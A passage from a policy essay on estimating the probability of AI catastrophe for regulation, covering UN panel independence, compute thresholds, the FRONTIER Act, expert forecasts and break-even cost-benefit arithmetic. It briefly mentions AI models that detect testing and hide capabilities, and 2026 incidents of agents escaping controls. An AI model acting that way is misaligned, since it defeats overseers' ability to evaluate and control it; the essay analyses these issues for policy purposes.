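The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports narrower concerns from other governments. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it described as a manager at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have opposed any Russian nominee, but others can check whether he works at a state bank and judge how much that matters. China urged the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, a "core issue", as many developing countries also want. An open request about the agenda is ordinary politics, though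 a panel that produces one report a year has to give up something else to meet it. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

Nearly all the negotiators worried about corporate influence. The United Nations' June 2025 draft resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final version requires it. Yet Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* include posts at Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

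Panel members disclose their interests to the UN, but the public cannot see the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* and point out that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The critics stress that they have no evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the panel.

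A useful test for US advisory committees was whether whoever paid a member stood to gain from a particular answer. An AI developer's employee would have a strong conflict over a catastrophe figure, since a low figure would mean lighter rules. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and a high figure could help such organisations raise money. This conflict is weaker, because no rule would take effect against LawZero if the figure were low, but it also belongs in a public declaration.

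There is no public record of a government or company trying to change the wording of a finding in either report. That may be because the findings have no legal force, so there is little to gain from changing them, or because the panel members discuss their drafts in private. There is too little evidence to tell.

The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027, the same year the UN begins a review at which the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference. Members could therefore be deciding how to describe catastrophe while governments decide whether to change or continue the panel. The Assembly must also fill all 40 seats again when the present terms end in February 2029, and the panel relies on voluntary contributions. A government that dislikes a finding has no vote on the text, but it can respond through the review, the appointments or funding.

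### Developers decide what outsiders can see

Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, by the count the UN panel uses. The panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that many of the panel's own claims about AI's abilities come from developers or groups close to them, and that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this.

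An AI developer owns the system that assessors need to examine and can set conditions on their access. Companies in the chemical cases did not have this control. Denka, for example, could dispute EPA's interpretation of the mouse studies, but it could not stop anyone from reading them.

Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. According to the panel, the developers set these thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them, whereas independent assessors examine medicines and aircraft to common standards. Without such assessment, the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill.

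Some tests also need access to a model's internal workings. One method is to train a separate program to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use it on a proprietary model only if the developer gives them that access.

A developer that grants assessors access can set conditions on what they study, what they must redact and when they publish. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. Readers can't judge a redaction without seeing what was removed, but if the assessor marks it, they at least know that something is missing. Limits on scope deserve more attention, because the published report may contain no trace of a question that the company and the assessor excluded from the start. Delays also matter, because a finding that arrives after a panel has finished its annual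 report has to wait for the next one.

Assessors who could lose their access also have a reason to phrase things carefully, much as IPCC authors anticipate what governments will not accept. The UN panel relies on outside testers for some of its evidence, including measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of how quickly AI agents are improving. If such a group needed a developer's permission to test a model, the terms of that permission could affect what the panel can report.

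Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, and the panel warns that they may then hide what they can do. Toxicologists do not have this problem, and full access would not solve it, because a company may not know how its own model behaves outside a test.

### The numbers that already have legal force

The AI thresholds in law today measure the computation used to train a model, not the chance that it will cause a disaster. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A computing cluster that performs 10¹⁸ useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 116 days. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not dangerous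 despite the computation used to train it, so the threshold works like a Codex limit in a trade dispute.

The training-compute threshold has a great practical advantage because a developer can count operations without anyone having to agree on the probability of catastrophe. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and Campbell's law applies to it directly. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to stop training just below it, or to shift computing power from training the model to answering questions with it.

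Politicians have fought over the duties as well as the threshold. In November 2023, while the act was under negotiation, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models in place of binding rules. Both France and Germany had young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. This dispute would have arisen with any threshold.

In California the argument was partly about whether the scale of a model's training is a good measure of its danger. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Technology companies had also opposed the bill, but researchers can test his objection against evidence. California still used 10²⁶ operations again in the law it passed in 2025.

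The EU also has a scientific panel, and its work is closer to legal consequences than the UN panel's. Its tasks include advising on which models pose systemic risk, according to a call for members by the European Commission (2025). Its membership rules are correspondingly stricter. Under a European Union regulation (2025), the experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems, so the UN panel's four technology company employees would not qualify. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties for models that pose systemic risk has a direct interest in the EU panel's advice. This makes the panel a more likely target than the UN panel for the kind of campaign that Denka ran against EPA.

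## What would follow if an AI catastrophe probability entered cost-benefit analysis

Today's AI laws use the number of operations in a model's training, so regulators don't have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. An agency would find it harder to avoid that estimate if it had to show that the benefits of a costly AI rule justified its costs. The agency would multiply a very uncertain probability by an enormous loss, and a small change in the probability would change the result by billions of dollars.

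### What American agencies must show

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules, and an office in the White House reviews the estimates. The instructions are in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB replaced the 2003 text in 2023 but withdrew the new version in February 2025 and restored the old one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 2003 text with the proposed replacement.

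Under the 2003 text of the circular, an agency whose rule has annual effects of $1 billion or more should analyse the uncertainty formally, with probabilities where it can. If data are missing, it may ask experts for those probabilities, and if the science is too uncertain for that, it may describe scenarios without assigning them probabilities. When an agency cannot put a figure on a benefit, it may calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. For a catastrophe, that calculation gives a break-even probability, at which a rule's expected benefits equal its costs. An agency could therefore follow the circular without adopting an official probability.

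A separate executive order of January 2025 could stop an expensive AI rule regardless of the probability of catastrophe. It requires agencies to name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs.

No known AI rule has used a probability of catastrophe. Existing rules for the most advanced models mostly require safety plans, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. A company can meet all of these requirements without stating a probability.

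The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require outside assessors to check whether the largest developers reduce risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account "the probability and magnitude" of both. This is cost-benefit analysis of a single model, although the definition does not require a number. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", a phrase that a New York State Senate bill also uses, and an assessor would have to decide how probable a risk must be to count as material.

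The bill has five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, one House member was still pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 other or related AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

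### What recent estimates measure

Several recent studies give probabilities, mostly of different events. Two reuse a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no time limit. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the question word for word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave an adapted version to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

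In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if companies and governments took no new precautions.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. The survey asked for separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

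| Who answered | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | None given | Median answer in the 40–60% band |
| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Same as the researchers | None given | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | Five years | Mean 21.5% |
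| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Median 1% (slow progress) or 5% (rapid) |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |

The researchers disagreed widely around their median, with the middle 90% of their answers running from 0% to 70%. The rows differ partly because different people answered and partly because the questions were different. An official who wanted a high number could quote the 21.5% as the chance of a catastrophe, even though an event that killed nobody could qualify. If an agency values each death at $13 million, a million deaths cost $13 trillion, which is 130 times the financial loss that Saeri and colleagues put in the same category. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to the thresholds could move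 a risk across the 10% line.

### A rule that costs $20 billion

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI rule costs $20 billion a year and cuts p, the yearly chance of an event that would kill 10 million people, by a tenth. If the agency values each death at $13 million, the event would cost $130 trillion.

yearly benefit = p × 0.1 × $130 trillion = p × $13 trillion

The break-even probability is $20 billion divided by $13 trillion, or about 0.15% a year. An estimate of 0.01% gives a benefit of $1.3 billion, far below the $20 billion cost, so the rule fails. An estimate of 2% gives $260 billion, so the rule passes, with benefits exceeding costs by $240 billion. Each additional tenth of a percentage point adds $13 billion a year to the estimated benefit.

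The 2026 expert forecasts fall on both sides of the line. The next table shows the formula's results when each median is spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Forecast up to | Slow progress: yearly chance | Benefit | Rapid progress: yearly chance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | $2 billion | 0.22% | $29 billion |
| 2050 | 0.04% | $5 billion | 0.21% | $27 billion |
| 2100 | 0.03% | $4 billion | 0.14% | $18 billion |

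The rule fails if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, it passes with the 2030 and 2050 forecasts but narrowly fails with the 2100 forecast. An official could get either answer from the same survey by choosing the scenario or end date.

These yearly chances are probably too low for the invented event, because the survey asked about more than 800 million deaths, and an event that kills 10 million should be at least as likely. A toll of 800 million deaths would also lower the break-even probability to about 0.002% a year, and the rule would then pass on every forecast in the table.

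Counting only American deaths would raise the break-even probability. The 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on people in the United States and to report foreign effects separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if they made up the same share of the 10 million dead, the break-even probability would rise to nearly 4% a year. The 1995 dispute over the money value of lives could then return as a dispute over whether to count foreign deaths.

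### When pressure pays

Each tenth of a percentage point in the estimate changes the calculation by $13 billion, which gives a rough idea of the incentive to move it. But a company gains only if the decision changes. To defeat the rule, opponents have to reduce the estimate thirteenfold if every credible estimate is near 2%, but only by a quarter if the estimate is 0.2%.

Suppose one developer would bear a quarter of the rule's cost, or $5 billion a year. A campaign that made the rule 10 percentage points more likely to fail would be worth $500 million a year to that developer. Supporters of the rule have the same opportunity when the estimate is just below the threshold. EPA cited a possible fivefold error as a reason to drop its ethylene oxide value. An error of that size could reverse the decision on the AI rule at any estimate between 0.03% and 0.77%.

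Credible people disagree by much more than that. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Spread evenly over the years, those figures are about 0.3% and 0.002% a year. Each side could find a respectable estimate without having to invent one, and argue that the people who held it belonged on the panel.

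The incentive would be weaker if cost-benefit analysis had little influence on the decision. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on American regulation. Agencies often write the analysis after choosing the rule. A legal duty to show that benefits exceed costs, like the test in the FRONTIER Act, would make the number harder to ignore.

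### Who would want which number

Developers would generally gain from a low estimate if they had to pay for the rule, but their public statements have not followed that interest closely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI pledged to do so and paused training of its most capable models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

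Those warnings may be sincere, but some companies could also profit from a high estimate. A rule with large fixed costs hurts a small developer more than a large one. The FRONTIER Act would instead burden large developers more, because its outside assessments apply only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Under that Act, a high estimate would benefit smaller rivals and the companies that sell assessments.

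A government may want a low estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe to help it resist domestic rules, and a high one to help it defend restrictions on foreigners' access to AI. A country whose companies lead in AI has a reason to play down the risk in its own rules, while a country that is behind may welcome a high estimate as grounds for international limits. In June, President Trump's government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In September, according to Lau and colleagues, Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax", but he signed a safety accord with AI executives on the 29th.

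Safety advocates would press for a high estimate, or for an event defined broadly enough to produce one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that an earlier federal proposal, which appeared in June, did too little about the dangers. Opponents of strict rules can argue for higher cost estimates instead. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants agencies to measure lost innovation in their analyses of AI rules. This cost is real but hard to estimate. Adding $20 billion in lost innovation to the cost of the invented rule would double the break-even probability to 0.31%.

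Many experts have already announced a number, so their reputations are at stake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eight well-known people whose estimates of "doom" range from 10–20% to 99.9%, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. A panel of the three people with the highest estimates would average more than 90%, and a panel of the three with the lowest would average about 17%. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, is listed at 20%. If either body published 20%, critics would say it had adopted its chair's opinion, while a much lower figure would be awkward for him.

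### What an official can learn from a biased adviser

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel examined this problem in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker does not, and their preferences differ by a known amount. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The official wants a rule as strict as the danger warrants, while the adviser wants it stricter by 0.1. If the official believed precise reports, an adviser who saw a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4. The official would expect this and subtract 0.1, but the adviser would then exaggerate more, so the official could not rely on any precise report.

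An adviser can report honestly if the report is vague. If the adviser can say only "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for a danger above it, the official sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any lower danger the adviser prefers 0.15, and at any higher danger 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie. The report can be more detailed when the adviser and the official want closer levels of strictness. Seven levels are possible if their preferences differ by 0.01 instead of the 0.1 in this example. If they differ by 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from the report.

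An expert's known bias makes a figure such as 0.17% hard to trust, even if the expert calculated it honestly. When the official only has to accept or reject a rule, it also matters whether a statement goes against the speaker's bias. An advocate who would support the rule at a risk of 0.05% has a reason to report "above break-even" for any risk over 0.05%. It would be much more informative if the same advocate admitted that the risk was below break-even, or if a developer warned that it was above.

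The UN panel's statement that catastrophe "may" occur is very imprecise, but the model does not show that bias produced it. Real advisers can also show their evidence and may lose their reputations if caught exaggerating. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found in "A Model of Expertise" (2001) that a decision-maker benefits from consulting a second adviser if the two have opposite biases, but not if they are biased in the same direction. This favours a panel with known differences over one whose members have similar interests.

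### Why this number is harder to defend than a cancer risk

EPA and Texas disagreed about ethylene oxide, but both had data on the same workers. No comparable data exist for an AI catastrophe. Reactor engineers can estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and generators, whereas AI researchers have not agreed on which failures would combine to cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how agents escape controls, but little about how likely an escape is to cause 10 million deaths.

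Without such records, the choice of experts and questions largely determines the estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed existential risks in stages over several months (Hadshar). The two groups' estimates of AI risk still differed by roughly a factor of ten, according to Kauk. Among the experts, 42% had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Anyone who disliked the result could contest the selection of participants, though this difference does not make either group wrong. In related work, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed how they asked the question.

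Independent experts are also scarce, because many specialists work for developers or depend on them for access. Kauk concludes that AI models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments either, and 18% of the models' explanations in that study mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. The 241 models' estimates did vary far less than the researchers' estimates, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But developers influence a model's answers through training, so using the models' average would give an interested party a way to change the estimate.

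Half of those 241 models had appeared since 5 March 2026, eight months before Kauk tested them. EPA took decades to replace its formaldehyde value, but the chemical did not change in that time. The AI systems an estimate describes could be obsolete before the public had finished commenting on a rule. Critics could always ask for an update, and sometimes they would be right, which would make delay a more effective tactic than it was for chemicals.

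The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies promise, unlike a cancer risk per unit of exposure. If developers agree to slow down voluntarily, the risk without a rule falls and so does the rule's benefit. A company could therefore cite its own promises to get a lower estimate, then break them after the rule failed the cost-benefit test. The agency would have to forecast the industry's behaviour as well as the technology.

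### The case for writing the number down

An agency that decides on the $20 billion rule by comparing its costs and benefits relies on a probability of catastrophe even if it doesn't publish one. If the other inputs are right, adopting the rule implies a risk of at least 0.15% a year, and rejecting it as too costly implies a lower risk. When the number is left out of the analysis, people who might correct that judgment can't see it.

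Opponents of regulation make such judgments too. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues there is "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would hold back extraordinary benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes this use of cost-benefit analysis and notes that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent supporter of the method, recommends that regulators instead choose the least costly way of reaching their goal when risks are catastrophic. That avoids comparing the catastrophe with the cost, but somebody still has to decide how much safety to aim for.

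A benefit that is left out tends to count as zero, as deaths from fine particles now do in EPA's totals. The legal scholar Dan Farber argues more generally that American agencies seem blind to important benefits of the rules they are repealing (*Regulatory Blind Spots*, 2026). An AI rule judged without a probability of catastrophe would be especially vulnerable to this problem, since nearly all its benefit might come from preventing an event that has never happened.

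The argument for publishing is strong, but it supports showing the assumptions more than it supports giving one official figure. An official may reject a rule because it is unlawful or because a cheaper one exists, without having any view on the 0.15% figure. A single number based on weak evidence can also mislead, as the Reactor Safety Study's comparison with meteorites did. Even a precise figure may settle little. In some versions of the economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid very small risks of extinction. If the assumed loss is that large, nearly any probability above zero justifies the rule, and the dispute is then about whether the model is right.

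### Individual estimates and fixed questions

Publishing each member's estimate would show a split that can't be seen in an average. Because the 2023 survey data are public, Kauk could compare the full spread of human answers with the models'. Publication would also show how much one member's estimate affects the result. If one member of a 40-person panel moves from 0.1% to 40%, the average rises by one percentage point, worth $130 billion a year in the invented example, while the median barely moves.

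Panel members could still coordinate to shift a median. Experts also find it harder to revise an estimate published under their name, and an employer or government can see whom to pressure. Saeri and colleagues kept individual answers anonymous for this kind of reason, but readers then cannot check whether experts with commercial interests gave lower figures. A reasonable compromise is to publish each estimate with the expert's field and type of employer but no name, though this might still identify people on a small panel.

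Asking the same published questions each year makes changes in the answers visible. The Harvard survey added a phrase to the original question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, so part of the gap between its results and the researchers' may come from the wording. Published wording also helps outsiders find mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked people what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but an early report presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. Readers noticed the error and the institute corrected the report, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

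Fixing the question gives power to whoever writes it. A company might accept permanent annual estimates if the definition excluded the most likely kind of disaster. *CENTRY* (2026) goes further and proposes a continually updated risk rating that determines the regulatory response when a component exceeds its limit. An automatic response makes it harder for officials to give way to lobbying, but it creates a very strong incentive to dispute a rating just above the limit. One of the proposal's theorems shows that regulation lowers the expected risk, assuming the action taken has some minimum chance of working. A regulator would first need evidence for that assumption.

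### Ranges and averages

The Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its uncertainty, which is a familiar argument for reporting ranges. A range also makes it less useful to fight over small changes to the estimate. But if the range includes the break-even point, the official can choose a value within it that supports either decision, and either side can widen the range by finding one more qualified expert with an extreme estimate.

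How a panel combines the estimates matters even more. Suppose half its members say 0.01% a year and half say 2%. The average is about 1%, which gives a benefit of $131 billion. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them and gives less weight to high values, is 0.14%. That reduces the benefit to $18 billion, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. Forecasting researchers have used both methods. A panel should choose one before it sees the estimates, and also publish the result of the other.

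### Separate bodies and disclosure

A body that estimates the risk but does not write the rule has less reason to adjust its estimate to suit a policy. The IRIS value for formaldehyde gave outsiders an independent figure to check the rule-writers against, but a memorandum was enough to sideline the programme. Without a secure budget and fixed terms, a separate body may just be easier for opponents to attack.

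The FRONTIER Act has some of this protection. Outside assessors would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and report their funding, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be too risky. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that a federal watchdog would report each year on whether the assessors remained independent. Yet the official who licenses the assessors would also write their rules, so a change of government could affect both the licensing and the rules. Each applicant would propose its own methods, and if developers can choose their assessor, they will have a reason to pick a lenient one.

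Disclosing interests is easy and lets an official judge which way an expert might lean, but the evidence that it corrects for bias is poor. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The experiment was far removed from AI policy, but its result is a good reason not to let disclosure replace limits on who can vote. Companies can also fund an expert through a foundation whose name reveals little about its donors.

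### Break-even tests without an official probability

An agency can avoid asking a panel for one decisive number by publishing the break-even probability and letting the responsible official explain why the risk seems higher or lower than that. The Department of Homeland Security has used such tests for counterterrorism rules, where no one can calculate the chance of an attack with much confidence. The approach keeps the value judgment with the official and leaves the panel to describe the evidence.

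Pressure would then move to the other inputs. The table shows the yearly break-even probability for the same $20 billion rule.

| Deaths in the event | Rule cuts the risk by 1% | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.15% | 0.015% | 0.003% |

Supporters can make the rule look easy to justify by assuming that the disaster would be larger or the rule more effective, and opponents can do the reverse. The evidence on effectiveness may be even thinner than the evidence on the probability of catastrophe. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five when experts assumed practical precautions, but they were judging a whole set of measures, not one rule. The spent-fuel decision showed how much these assumptions can matter when the probability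 stays the same. An agency should therefore publish the whole table, not only the cell it prefers.

Break-even tests work best for cheap rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments do not yet have agencies able to evaluate AI risks well, and that requirements such as registering large models have little downside in the meantime. If registration cost $20 million a year and reduced the chance of the 10-million-death event by one part in a thousand, it would break even if the event's annual probability were 0.015%, a tenth of the figure for the $20 billion rule. Registration would pass that test under all the expert forecasts from 2026, slow or rapid, so nobody would gain much by disputing them.
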